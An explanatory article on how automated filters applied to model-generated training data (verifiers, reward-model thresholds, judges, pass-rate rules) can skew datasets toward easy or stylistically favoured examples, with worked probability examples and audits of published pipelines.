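# Selection biases introduced by automated filtering of generated training data

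## How generated training data is filtered, and how a filter can be biased

Language models learn from examples, such as a question with its answer, a programming task with working code, or a conversation with a good reply. Developers now have language models write many of these examples. Training examples that a model has written wholly or in part are called generated data, or synthetic data. Before training on this data, developers usually pass it through one or more filters, which are automated rules that keep or discard each example.

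Long, Wang and colleagues (2024) write in *On LLMs-Driven Synthetic Data Generation, Curation, and Evaluation* that people generate training data because human examples are expensive, hardly exist in some fields, and may contain personal information. A model can write as many examples as anyone wants, but many will be bad. According to the paper, some have wrong facts or labels because models hallucinate, and others are irrelevant or repetitive because the prompts were vague.

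Filtering can remove a large share of the generated data. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) discarded 1,542 of its 4,413 generated records of AI agents working through tasks, most often because the finished work was wrong or incomplete. Discarding data may also help the trained model. In *Terminal-Universe* (2026), which concerns agents that work on a computer's command line, a model trained only on the harder examples that had passed a correctness check scored 55.4, while training on all the harder examples, twice as many, gave 53.2. Each score has a spread of two to three points, so the gain is uncertain, but discarding half the data evidently did no harm.

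A filter can also throw away good examples, and not at random. Correct examples may fail more often when they are hard, unusual, or open to reasonable disagreement among competent judges. The filtered dataset is then cleaner than the original but also easier and more uniform than its developers intended.

### The kinds of filter

Most filters belong to one of a few types, and a single pipeline often uses several.

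- A verifier checks correctness, for instance against a known answer or by running code. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the company Reflection, a programming task qualifies only if its tests fail on the original code and pass once the reference fix is in place.
- A reward-model threshold keeps the responses that score highest, say the top quarter. A reward model is a model trained on preferences that gives each response a numerical score.
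- A judge rating comes from a judge, a language model prompted to rate or compare examples. The pipeline in *FineInstructions* (2026) keeps question-and-answer pairs that a judge rates at least 4 out of 5.
- An agreement filter, or consensus filter, keeps an example only if several models, or several runs of one model, agree. In *Learning What to Fail On* (2026), one judge left 16,147 examples, two left 9,312 and three left 6,438.
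- A pass-rate filter has a model attempt each task several times and keeps tasks with a middling share of successes. The range in *VeriGraph* (2026) is 0.1 to 0.8 over eight attempts, which means one to six successes.
- Length, perplexity and pattern rules look only at the text. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model, and a rule might discard anything above a set value as probable gibberish. The developers of *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) removed reasoning that repeated itself, along with phrases that suggested loyalty to a nation or party.
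- Near-duplicate removal compares examples with one another. Reflection cut each text into overlapping strings of seven characters and treated two texts as duplicates if they had at least 95% of their combined distinct strings in common.

Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*, planted known faults in generated data and found that a hallucination filter and a reward-model filter rejected largely different examples. They concluded that a pipeline needs both. However, a second filter can also reject good examples that the first would have kept.

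### Three published pipelines

In *R3*, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) set out to train a reward model that explains its scores. They sampled 20,000 varied examples from public datasets, each with a response to evaluate and a known correct score. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, then wrote an explanation and predicted a score for each one.

Anugraha and colleagues then applied two filters. The first dropped every example on which the predicted score differed from the known one, because the explanation would then support the wrong score. This left about 14,000 examples. For the second filter, Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, scored each remaining example five times. They dropped the examples it got right all five times, because a model would learn little from them, and were left with about 4,000.

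If difficulty is measured by model failure, the first step removes examples that are hard for the large model, DeepSeek-R1, and the second removes examples that are easy for the small model, Qwen3-4B. The remaining examples are those that DeepSeek-R1 got right on its one recorded prediction and Qwen3-4B got wrong at least once in five. Some of the 6,000 examples removed in the first step may have been sound but too hard for DeepSeek-R1, and no later step restores them. A set of 4,000 "challenging" examples can therefore still lack the most challenging ones.

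Meta had combined quality and difficulty differently for its Llama 3 models in 2024. It counted an example as high quality if its reward-model score fell in the top quartile or if a Llama judge gave it the highest rating. These two signals often disagreed. Meta scored difficulty by counting the distinct intentions in a prompt and by having Llama rate it on a three-point scale. When it thinned out similar examples, it ranked them by quality multiplied by difficulty, so a harder example could be kept over one with a higher quality score.

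Pipelines have since grown much longer. Reflection began with several million tasks for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), some generated and some from vendors or open collections, and ended with nearly one million. The same family of models had both written and judged the generated office tasks, so Reflection added a majority vote by a different family. This is a sensible guard against self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs. About 42% of the tasks passed the vote. Reflection kept some mathematics questions only if several solvers independently reached the same answer. It also removed tasks that a model solved reliably and, for command-line work, tasks that a strong model never solved.

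Such pipelines also select for qualities other than correctness. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes using a judge to rank candidate answers against one another. The model's developers list a more consistent style and clearer, more professional language among the improvements from training on the ranked data.

### Acceptance rates and selection bias

The acceptance rate is the share of examples of a given kind that pass a filter. Selection bias is a change in the make-up of a dataset that occurs when acceptance depends on a trait the filter was not meant to select for. Suppose a filter meant to remove faulty examples is applied to 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard examples, all correct, and its acceptance rate is 90% for the easy ones and 45% for the hard ones. The filtered set has 900 easy and 450 hard examples, so the hard share has fallen from a half to a third.

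A filter that accepted 10% of every kind of example would shrink the dataset without changing its proportions, so a low acceptance rate alone is not a bias. A change in proportions is not a bias either if it is intended. Anugraha and colleagues meant to remove easy examples in their second step, but any loss of sound, hard examples in the first was a side effect. A bias can also involve a trait other than difficulty. Reflection's mathematics checker can only compare short answers, so questions that ask for a proof or a written explanation were never accepted, however good they were.

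A filter can also favour harder data. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026) used prompts to generate questions about German law at four levels of difficulty. Questions at the lowest level ask what a clause states, while those at the highest require several sections of a statute. A reviewing model kept 23,905 of 31,777 question-answer pairs. It mostly rejected pairs from the two lowest levels, where questions often repeated one another, and kept all 441 pairs at the highest. Bashir and colleagues take this as a sign that the filter removes noise and keeps the rare, complex examples. It could also mean that the reviewing model was bad at finding faults in complicated questions.

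### Faulty or hard

To measure selection bias, a developer has to compare acceptance rates among good examples, and so must know which examples are good. The filter's own record often doesn't show this. When a model fails a task on every attempt, the task may be very hard, but the reference answer may also be wrong, the question may leave out something essential, or the test may reject correct solutions. The central problem in filtering generated data is that a record of failures alone does not distinguish these faulty examples from hard ones.

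When a model repeatedly fails a task, developers mostly discard the task. Reflection's team acknowledges that repeated failure does not prove a task impossible or badly specified, but uses it as a practical criterion. *CUA-Gym* (2026), a collection of computer-use tasks, first removed about 3,100 tasks by majority vote, then dropped another 1,278 that a teacher model either never solved or solved trivially.

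Discarding questions that a model always fails has some justification beyond convenience. *MindLoom* (2026) has to discard a question if a model answers it wrongly in all three attempts, because there is no verified answer to train on. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task if every attempt fails. *LongZero* (2026) also examined the questions its model consistently failed and found that many were defective, for example because two source documents gave conflicting values. It kept only questions that the model answered correctly at least once and wrongly at least once, which left 13.1% of the questions for one model and 17.7% for another.

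In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's failure on a task coincides with a fault in the task. They used SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks taken from GitHub rather than generated. A fairly small model tried each task eight times. Of the tasks it never solved, 74% had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. The audit counted a test as faulty only if it rejected an actual alternative fix when run. In one case, adding one sentence to the task description raised the model's successes from zero to seven out of eight.

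A score of zero was thus strong evidence that a task was flawed, but dropping every task that scored zero would still have been a poor filter. About a quarter of these tasks had no such test. During training, the model began to solve some of the never-solved tasks that had survived the audit, succeeding on 7.6% of attempts, while its success rate on the flawed ones stayed at 0.8%. The filter would also have caught only 40% of all flawed tasks, because the model sometimes solved the rest.

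In *X-Coder* (2026), by contrast, difficulty explains most of one model's failures better than broken problems do. The developers gave several models one attempt at each of a set of generated programming problems. A version of DeepSeek-R1 passed every test on 24% of the problems, and GPT-5 at high effort did so on 67%. This means that GPT-5 solved at least 43% of the whole set where DeepSeek-R1 failed, which is more than half of DeepSeek-R1's failures. The developers suspect that problems are broken mainly among the 3% on which even GPT-5 passed fewer than a fifth of the tests.

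The gap between the two results probably comes partly from the number of attempts and partly from the tasks. A GitHub issue often omits details that its tests require, whereas a programming puzzle usually specifies the output in full. The share of failures caused by faulty tasks therefore varies, and a developer has to look at more than the failure to tell whether a task is faulty. Reflection did this for questions built from science forums. Its reviewing model flagged the reference answer as possibly wrong when several attempts agreed on a different answer, and classed a question as ambiguous when a rejected answer was defensible under another reading.

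### Measures of difficulty

"Hard" also needs a measure. The usual ones are the school grade or expert rating that people assign, how often a specified model fails, a judge's rating, and training loss, which is high when a model predicts the example's text poorly. A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, with one marked as better. For these pairs, researchers use the reward gap, which is the difference between the two responses' scores. A small gap suggests that the pair is hard to judge. These measures can rank the same examples quite differently.

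Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, compared human measures with the results of thousands of models on six datasets. They used a formula from educational testing, in which a model of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $\beta$ correctly with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

so that a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. Fitting this to the results gives every question a difficulty score that owes nothing to human opinion. Most human measures barely correlated with it. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with model difficulty on one mathematics dataset and −0.08 on another. Longer answers went with harder questions on the second of these (0.56) but with easier ones on a broad set of exam questions (−0.28).

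A model's own rating of how hard something is is no better a guide to human difficulty. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), models predicted what percentage of students would solve problems from American school mathematics tests, and the correlations with real results ranged from −0.139 to 0.137. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models' ratings agreed more with one another than with human difficulty, and that they tended to be too low. Agreement among several judges is therefore weak evidence that a difficulty rating is right.

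Even two versions of one measure can conflict. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, calculated the reward gap between preferred and rejected responses in two ways. One used the scores of a separate reward model. For the other, they trained a small language model on a random sample of the preference pairs and measured how much more this training had raised the probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. On UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, the two gaps correlated only weakly. Some pairs with a large positive gap by the second method had a strongly negative gap by the first, meaning that the reward model scored the rejected response much higher. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) describes a pair with a large gap by both methods. Earlier research had recommended selecting pairs with a large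 gap by the first method, or a small gap by the second, so the first rule would keep this pair and the second would discard it.

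## What probability theory predicts a filter will do

One formula gives the effect of any filter on the mix of examples in a dataset, whichever measure of difficulty a developer uses. Predicting whether the new mix will produce a better or worse model is harder and requires much stronger assumptions.

### The acceptance formula

Let $P(x)$ be the share of generated examples that are of kind $x$, where the kinds might be easy and hard, or formal and chatty. Let $a(x)$ be the acceptance rate for that kind. A share $P(x)a(x)$ of all generated examples is then both of kind $x$ and accepted, and the sum of these shares over all kinds is the overall acceptance rate $A$. Among the kept examples, kind $x$ therefore has the share

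$$P(x \mid \text{kept}) = \frac{P(x)\,a(x)}{A}, \qquad A = \sum_{x'} P(x')\,a(x').$$

This equals $P(x)$ for every kind only if $a(x)$ is the same for every kind.

Ratios are often easier to work with, because $A$ cancels. The ratio of easy to hard examples after filtering is the ratio before, multiplied by $a(\text{easy})/a(\text{hard})$. When several filters run one after another, these factors multiply. Suppose each of three filters passes 90% of the easy examples that reach it and 70% of the hard ones. Together they pass 73% of the easy examples and 34% of the hard ones. A dataset that was half hard before filtering is then 32% hard.

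Some developers use the formula on purpose. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) describes a rule that accepts a sample with reward $r$ with probability $\exp((r - r_{\max})/\alpha)$, where $r_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the reward and a smaller $\alpha$ makes the filter stricter. A sample with a reward one point below another's passes 37% as often if $\alpha$ is 1, and 14% as often if $\alpha$ is 0.5. A common kind of reinforcement learning maximises reward with a penalty for moving away from the original model, and the accepted samples follow exactly the distribution it aims for. Training on samples filtered by reward therefore moves the model towards whatever the reward favours, including anything it favours by accident.

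A changed mix doesn't always produce a worse model. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, considered the case where acceptance depends only on the input, not its label. The relation between inputs and correct labels is then the same in the kept data as in the original. Given enough data, a learner that models this relation directly will converge to the same model from either dataset, as long as every input has some chance of acceptance. She tested this by making people under 30 nine times as likely as older people to enter a training set. For logistic regression, the disadvantage of the biased data shrank as the training set grew. The error rate of naive Bayes, which assumes an example's features are independent once its label is known, rose as more biased data was added.

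Zadrozny also proved that a developer can undo this kind of bias by giving each kept example the weight $A/a(x)$, the average pass rate divided by the pass rate for that kind of example. If a kind passes a tenth as often as the average, each kept example of it would count ten times. But weighting can't restore a kind of example that never passes.

If acceptance depends on both the input and the label, she concluded, a developer cannot learn the right relation between them from the selected data without also knowing what determined the selection. Most filters for generated data fall under this case, since they take both the prompt and the response as input. A correctness check is meant to change the relation by removing wrong answers. The selection becomes a problem when acceptance also depends on how hard the prompt was, or on which of several good answers the model gave.

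### A correctness check on four responses

Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts, half of them easy and half hard, and generates four responses to each. A verifier keeps every correct response and discards the rest. Each response passes with probability 0.9 if the prompt is easy and 0.1 if it is hard.

About 1,800 of the 2,000 responses to easy prompts pass, compared with about 200 of the 2,000 responses to hard prompts. About 90% of the kept responses are therefore to easy prompts, even though the prompts were evenly split and the verifier did not check difficulty.

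The filter also removes many hard prompts entirely. All four responses to a hard prompt fail with probability $0.9^4 = 0.656$, so about 328 of the 500 hard prompts are missing from the filtered data. The probability for an easy prompt is $0.1^4$, or one in 10,000.

These two losses need different remedies. If the developer keeps at most one response per prompt, the dataset has about 500 easy examples and 172 hard ones, which raises the hard share from 10% to 26%, but 328 hard prompts are still missing. Generating more responses to every prompt recovers most of them. With 16 responses per prompt, only 19% of the hard prompts are missing, and with 44, fewer than 1% are. But if the developer keeps every correct response, 90% of the examples are still easy, no matter how many responses are generated.

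Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, reach the same conclusion by treating a model's reasoning as a hidden variable between the question and the answer. In this framework, rejection sampling estimates which lines of reasoning lead to the correct answer, and the ideal training step averages over the accepted responses to each prompt, so that every prompt counts equally. They argue that sampling the same number of responses for every prompt departs from this ideal because the accepted responses lean towards easier prompts. In the example above, one accepted response takes about 1.1 attempts on an easy prompt and 10 on a hard one.

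### A judge that rewards style

Now suppose that a judge scores responses, and that the score depends partly on style:

$$\text{score} = \text{quality} + 0.5 \times \text{style} + \text{noise}.$$

Style could be length or a confident tone. Quality, style and noise are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Quality and style each have variance 1, and noise has variance 0.25. The weight of 0.5 is invented for illustration.

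The variance of the score is $1 + 0.5^2 \times 1 + 0.25 = 1.5$, so its standard deviation is 1.22. Let $\lambda$ be how far the average kept score lies above the overall average, in standard deviations of the score. For the top quarter of a normal distribution, $\lambda$ is 1.27. The averages among the kept responses are then

$$\text{mean quality} = \frac{1}{1.22}\,\lambda \approx 1.04, \qquad \text{mean style} = \frac{0.5}{1.22}\,\lambda \approx 0.52.$$

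The filter works, in that average quality rises by about one standard deviation. Style rises by half as much. A stricter threshold raises both, because cutting off the lowest of the remaining scores always increases $\lambda$:

| Share of responses kept | Mean quality | Mean style |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| 25% | 1.04 | 0.52 |
| 10% | 1.43 | 0.72 |
| 1% | 2.18 | 1.09 |

A developer therefore can't remove a style preference by being more selective. The preference would also be easy to miss by checking quality alone, because it lowers mean quality in the top quarter by only a tenth of a standard deviation, from the 1.14 that an equally noisy judge with no style preference would have given.

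The effect is much larger for individual responses. A response one standard deviation above average in both quality and style makes the top quarter 91% of the time. A response of the same quality but one standard deviation below average in style makes it 26% of the time.

The direction of the bias can be hard to see in the kept data. Quality and style were independent before filtering, but in the top quarter of responses their correlation is about −0.38, because a plain response is kept only if it is very good. A developer who studied only the kept responses would find that the stylish ones were worse on average, and might not suspect that the judge favoured them.

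### When a verifier helps

Both examples assume that the developer wants the original mix. Theories of training instead deal with how well a model performs after learning from the kept data, and the best-known result for generated data is about verifiers that make mistakes.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, consider inputs that each have one of two labels. A model writes the labels and gets a share $p$ of them wrong. The verifier accepts a correct label with probability $\phi$ and a wrong one with probability $\psi$, and a simple classifier then trains on whatever passes. They prove that, with unlimited data, the classifier becomes perfect if $p$ is below a breakdown point

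$$p^\star = \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}$$

and gets everything wrong if $p$ is above it. The reason is that correct labels make up $(1-p)\phi$ of the original data after filtering and wrong ones $p\psi$, and the breakdown point is where the two are equal. With endless data, the classifier simply follows the majority. Without a filter $p^\star$ is 0.5. A verifier that accepts 80% of correct labels and 20% of wrong ones raises it to 0.8, so the training can succeed even if most of the generated labels are wrong.

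This is a strong argument for filtering, but it ignores the loss of good examples. It assumes an unlimited supply of generated data, so only the ratio $\psi/\phi$ matters. Under that assumption, a verifier that accepts 8% of correct labels and 2% of wrong ones does as well as the one above, even though it keeps only a tenth as many examples.

The theorem also uses a single error rate for all the data, which can hide a problem with hard examples. In the four-response example, 10% of the responses to easy prompts are wrong and 90% of those to hard prompts are. Suppose the verifier now accepts all correct responses but also 20% of wrong ones. The overall error rate is 0.5, well below the breakdown point of 0.83. Yet about 2% of the accepted responses to easy prompts are wrong, compared with 64% of those to hard prompts. Wrong answers account for the entire rise in the hard share of the kept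 data, from 10% to 23%, so the rise isn't a real improvement in balance. If a verifier accepts some wrong answers, a developer has good reason to distrust the hard examples that pass.

Feng and colleagues tested the theory on two tasks. In the first, a small model learned to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices. Training on ten million unfiltered outputs of an earlier model produced a worse model than the earlier one, while filtering with an exact verifier nearly doubled the accuracy. In the second, Llama-2 wrote summaries of news articles, and the researchers kept those with the lowest perplexity. When Llama-2 measured the perplexity of its own summaries, the newly trained model beat the one that had written them. When a version of Llama-3 that was better at summarising measured it instead, the result was about as good as random selection. Feng and colleagues suggest that self-selection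 favours examples that are easy to learn, and they point out that it also changes which articles remain. The bias towards easy examples may partly explain the improvement.

Even a verifier that measures errors exactly can favour queries the model already answers well. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) study a model that predicts a number. The error in each generated answer is the model's own error plus random noise, and the verifier accepts the answer if the total is within a set tolerance. If the model gets a query badly wrong, its answer can pass only when the noise cancels enough of the error.

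For example, suppose the model's error is 0.1 on one query and 1 on another, and the filter's tolerance is 0.2. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, answers to the easier query pass 98% of the time and answers to the harder one practically never pass. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the rates are about 30% and 5%, so fewer answers pass overall but the data now includes some answers to the harder query.

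Sheen and Zhou show that when the noise is small compared with both the tolerance and the model's own error, training on the accepted answers leaves the error roughly unchanged. The model mostly learns what it could already do. Adding some noise reduces the error, but adding too much increases it. They liken this noise to sampling temperature, which controls how varied a language model's responses are.

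A stricter tolerance isn't always better. If training updates only some of the model's parameters, as developers often do to save computing power, the error can fall and then rise as the tolerance tightens. Fewer answers pass, and errors in the fixed parameters then have a larger effect. Sheen and Zhou find no such rise under the same conditions when training updates all the parameters.

### Keeping the easy or the hard examples

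A developer can also select examples directly by difficulty. The theory of this began with Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), who asked in *Beyond neural scaling laws* which part of a correctly labelled dataset is worth keeping. They studied a simple two-class classifier and treated an example as harder the closer it was to the boundary between the classes, as estimated by a briefly trained model.

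The best choice depended on how much data there was to begin with. It is better to keep the hard examples if examples are plentiful compared with the number of parameters, and the easy ones if they are scarce. Easy examples show roughly where the boundary is, while hard ones pin down its exact position, which is little use to a learner that hasn't yet located it approximately. Sorscher and colleagues saw the same switch when they trained an image classifier on photographs.

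Their result also depends on a good measure of difficulty. If the estimated boundary is 10 degrees off the true one, there is eventually nothing to gain from keeping less than 24% of the data. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, every measure they tried worsened the imbalance between classes, which is also a selection bias, and performance suffered until they partly rebalanced the classes. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that selection by such scores is generally unsuitable for keeping 30% of a dataset or less.

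Generated data may also have wrong labels. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) adds a generator that labels the examples using a boundary that may differ from the true one. It compares filters that keep the same share of a very large dataset and judge difficulty by an almost perfect boundary. Keeping the hardest examples gives the lowest error when the generator is also almost perfect, while keeping the easiest is best when the generator is poor.

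The reversal occurs because the generator's errors are mostly near the true boundary. If the generator's boundary is 20 degrees off, it mislabels 11% of all examples, but the error rate is 39% at a distance of 0.1 standard deviations from the true boundary and only 0.3% at one standard deviation. Keeping easy examples therefore indirectly favors correct ones. The problem of faulty and hard examples recurs here, since in this model both occur near the boundary.

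That theorem compares only filters that keep the same amount of data, so it doesn't establish whether to filter at all. In simulations, Dohmatob and colleagues varied the amount of data and the quality of the generator, and keeping everything worked best in three of the four combinations. A small set of hard examples worked best only when data was plentiful and the generator was strong. They also trained image classifiers, using another model both to label the examples and to select them. Keeping easy examples worked better when that model had been trained on 160,000 images, and keeping hard ones worked better when it had been trained on 1.2 million.

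Dohmatob and colleagues also use the theory to explain mixed results from language models. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, a model trained on 1,000 carefully chosen examples scored 56.7%, while one trained on the full pool of 59,000 scored 53.3%. On the hardest AIME problems, however, larger datasets mostly did better, with scores of 28.4% for 1,000 examples, 52.1% for 10,000 and 64.9% for a million. They argue that the base model was a strong generator for most of the problems and a weak one for the hardest.

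This explanation fits the numbers, but it was made after the fact. The scores come from several papers that used different training data, and a model trained on 114,000 examples did worse on the hardest problems than one trained on 10,000. The theory also matches these datasets only loosely, because its generator writes the training labels, whereas the solutions in these datasets were written by a larger model such as DeepSeek-R1, as the paper notes.

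*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) gives the most extreme result. If the labels and the measure of difficulty are both perfect and there are far more examples than input dimensions, the best filter keeps only about two examples per dimension, all of them very hard. With 1,000 dimensions and a million examples, it keeps about 2,000. The paper's formulas then give an error rate of about 0.02%, compared with about 0.8% for training on everything. The best examples lie in a thin band close to the boundary but not on it, and keeping the 2,000 nearest the boundary instead gives an error rate about 15% higher than the best filter's.

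He finds that when there are far fewer examples than dimensions, the best filter keeps the easiest 54% of the examples, again if the measure of difficulty is perfect. When the measure is less informative, it is worth keeping more of the data.

Part of the large gain may come from the loss function used in training. Dohmatob's analysis of the best filter uses squared error, and he links the slow progress of unfiltered training to losses of that type. Language models usually train with cross-entropy, which behaves differently once an example is clearly on the right side of the boundary, so filtering may help them less.

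### Assumptions that fail for language models

The acceptance formula follows from counting alone, so it holds for any filter and any model, but the acceptance rates must be measured. The theorems about when selection helps are less general.

The assumption that matters most here is that data is unlimited or very plentiful. A developer may have millions of examples but only a few of some rare kind, like the 172 surviving hard prompts described above. For these, every good example that a filter discards is a loss. The theorem by Feng and colleagues also requires that whether the filter keeps one example doesn't depend on the others, so it doesn't cover near-duplicate removal or any rule that keeps the top quarter.

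The classifiers in this theory mostly choose between two labels, one right and one wrong. A prompt to a language model can have many good responses, and there is no single boundary from which to measure its difficulty. The theory also doesn't model style, so its theorems can't describe a judge that rewards it. The results that favour hard examples require an accurate measure of difficulty, and the measures developers use often conflict.

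The simple classifiers have no prior training, while a language model has usually learned a great deal before it sees any filtered data. This could make heavy filtering safer than the theory implies. Sorscher and colleagues found that an image model pretrained on a large dataset could learn a new task as well from 10% of the examples as from all of them. However, these theorems mostly cover a single round of training, and repeated rounds need a separate theory.

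Finally, most of this work tests the model on inputs with the same mix as the unfiltered data. For generated data, that mix is whatever the generator and its prompts produced. If 90% of users' questions are easy, the dataset that filtering made 90% easy may suit them better than the original even split.

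## What filtered datasets contain compared with unfiltered ones

Developers often publish how many examples went into a filter and how many came out. They less often break those counts down by difficulty or subject, and a selection bias only shows up in the breakdown. The clearest audits of this kind date from 2023 and 2024. More recent figures mostly concern code and AI agents. An agent's training example is usually a trajectory, a full record of its actions on a task and the result of each one.

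### Difficulty

The best-known audit is in *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which examined MetaMathQA, a set of 395,000 mathematics examples generated by GPT-3.5. For part of the set, the model wrote new answers to problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems that people graded by difficulty from level 1 to level 5. A filter then kept the answers that matched the known ones. Level 5 was the largest of the five groups, so it held at least a fifth of the problems, but it supplied only 10.5% of the kept answers. For 51.1% of the level 5 problems, no correct answer remained.

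Tong and colleagues trace the bias to sampling the same number of answers for every problem. It was much weaker on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, most of which are easy enough to yield a correct answer. Few of the missing MATH problems are likely to have been faulty, since a small mathematics model, given enough attempts, reached the right final answer on more than 99% of 500 MATH test problems. The paper therefore proposes sampling hard problems more often. Wrong reasoning can also lead to a right answer, so somewhat fewer of the test problems would yield a sound training example.

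A newer model than GPT-3.5 would lose far fewer MATH problems, but harder tasks still show the same pattern. In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 programs per problem from a coding model with 7 billion parameters. At least one program passed every test for 98% of GSM8K problems, but for only 21% of programming competition problems. The paper is about picking the best program when a model is in use, not about building datasets, but a filter that required passing every test would have removed every program for 79% of the competition problems.

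In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) had two strong models attempt each software engineering task three to twelve times and kept only the successful trajectories. This filter removed 1,370 of the 2,438 tasks (56%) in SWE-Gym, the collection of GitHub tasks described earlier, because no attempt at them succeeded.

Much of this loss was probably legitimate cleaning, although it resembles the loss at level 5 of MATH. Zhang and colleagues found faulty tests in most of the SWE-Gym tasks that a smaller model never solved. They also gave that model 16 more attempts at unsolved tasks, with a larger budget. Of the tasks that stayed unsolved, 79% had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 34% of those the model now solved at least once. More attempts therefore help to separate hard tasks from faulty ones, though not completely.

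The collection was much easier after Zhang and colleagues removed or repaired the faulty tasks. Among tasks the model did not always solve, the share it never solved fell from 54% in the original pool to 19% in the audited collection. The pools differ slightly in other ways, but the comparison shows that a dataset can lose most of its apparently hard examples without much selection bias.

Some tasks are so long that hardly any attempt succeeds completely. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeNovoSWE*, had an agent write whole software projects from their documentation, and scored each trajectory by the share of tests that the project passed. They estimated each project's difficulty from the amount of code and two models' ratings. Harder projects tended to score lower, so a fixed threshold such as 0.95 would discard a disproportionate number of their trajectories. This relationship is partly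 a result of how they estimated difficulty, because they weighted the parts of the estimate to match the scores as closely as possible.

Zhao and colleagues instead required a score of 0.90 for the easiest projects and only 0.60 for the hardest. A model trained on the resulting data scored 50.0% and 27.1% on two benchmarks, slightly above the 48.1% and 25.0% from a fixed threshold of 0.95. A fixed threshold of 0.60 gave 48.8% and 26.4%, so admitting more imperfect work seems to have helped a little even without adjusting for difficulty.

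Pass-rate filters can remove most of a dataset. *SwS* (2025) generated competition-style mathematics problems and kept the 35% or so that a model answered correctly between 25% and 75% of the time. The two largest groups were the problems the model always solved and those it never solved.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) describes a rule for science problems that is especially strict because science data and the checks on it are noisier. A strong model's success rate on a problem must exceed a weak model's by at least 0.5. Any science problem that the strong model solves less than half the time is therefore removed, however good it is.

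The examples that survive filtering also depend on which model made the attempts. *TreeFlex* (2026) filtered the same 500 SWE-Gym tasks for two agents, keeping a task for an agent if that agent had both succeeded and failed on it. This left 217 tasks for one agent and 191 for the other, with 158 in common. A developer who reuses a dataset filtered for another model therefore gets a range of difficulty chosen for that model.

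### Subject matter

*AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) filtered Alpaca, a set of 52,002 instructions with responses from an OpenAI model. It used ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of each response from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5. A model trained on the filtered set was better overall than one trained on the full set. When three people compared the two models' responses to 160 prompts, the model trained on the filtered set won on 63, tied on 64 and lost on 33.

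The filter removed 88.16% of the coding examples, compared with 82.25% of all examples. The model trained on the filtered data showed no advantage on 7 of 29 skills, including coding. Chen and colleagues attribute the coding result to the loss of coding data.

Their numbers support that explanation only weakly. The coding examples fell from 718 to 85, but a filter that treated every subject alike would still have left only about 127, so most of the loss came from the size of the overall cut rather than a bias against code. Models trained on the filtered data also scored slightly higher on HumanEval, a standard programming test, than models trained on the full dataset or on 9,000 random examples, although a random sample would usually contain more code. The differences are about one problem out of 164, so they don't show that filtering helped coding either. If the coding examples contained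 more errors than the rest, the filter would have been right to reject more of them.

A filter for difficulty can change the mix of subjects and sources indirectly. Song and colleagues kept only successful trajectories, then removed those that were very long, badly formatted, or from tasks that the two models always solved. The table shows the effect on the three collections for which they give a final count. I calculated the shares from their counts, as percentages of the three collections combined.

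| Collection | Successful trajectories | Kept | Acceptance rate | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 5,685 | 2,948 | 52% | 16% | 23% |
| SWE-rebench | 10,861 | 7,157 | 66% | 31% | 57% |
| R2E-Gym | 18,398 | 2,462 | 13% | 53% | 20% |

R2E-Gym probably lost so much data because the models always solved many of its tasks. Its tasks are synthetic and come from only 10 software projects, while those in SWE-rebench are real and come from 1,429. By removing so much of R2E-Gym, the filters also made the data more varied.

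A filter is harder to judge from the kept data alone. *From Procedures to Permissions* reports that its kept records span software engineering, data analytics, security and other fields, and that filtering did not concentrate them in a single field. But a filter could remove half the records in one field and a tenth in another and still leave a wide spread. An acceptance rate for each field would show whether this happened. The paper does count the reasons for rejection: 895 records had wrong or incomplete work, 431 did not genuinely use the skill they were meant to demonstrate, 385 were unnatural, and 129 broke a rule on protected files. These counts add up to more than the 1,542 discarded records, so some records failed for more than one reason.

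Rejections can also fall mostly on one kind of example. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) describes a benchmark for judges, not a training set, in which a model planted an error in each of 2,092 answers. An automatic filter flagged 431 of these errors as too obvious, and 254 of the 431 were critical omissions. One of the benchmark's developers checked all 431 answers, confirmed that each had the intended error and the right label, and kept them. Removing them would have shrunk the benchmark by a fifth, but the effect on scores would have been small, at most 2.4 points for any judge under any condition.

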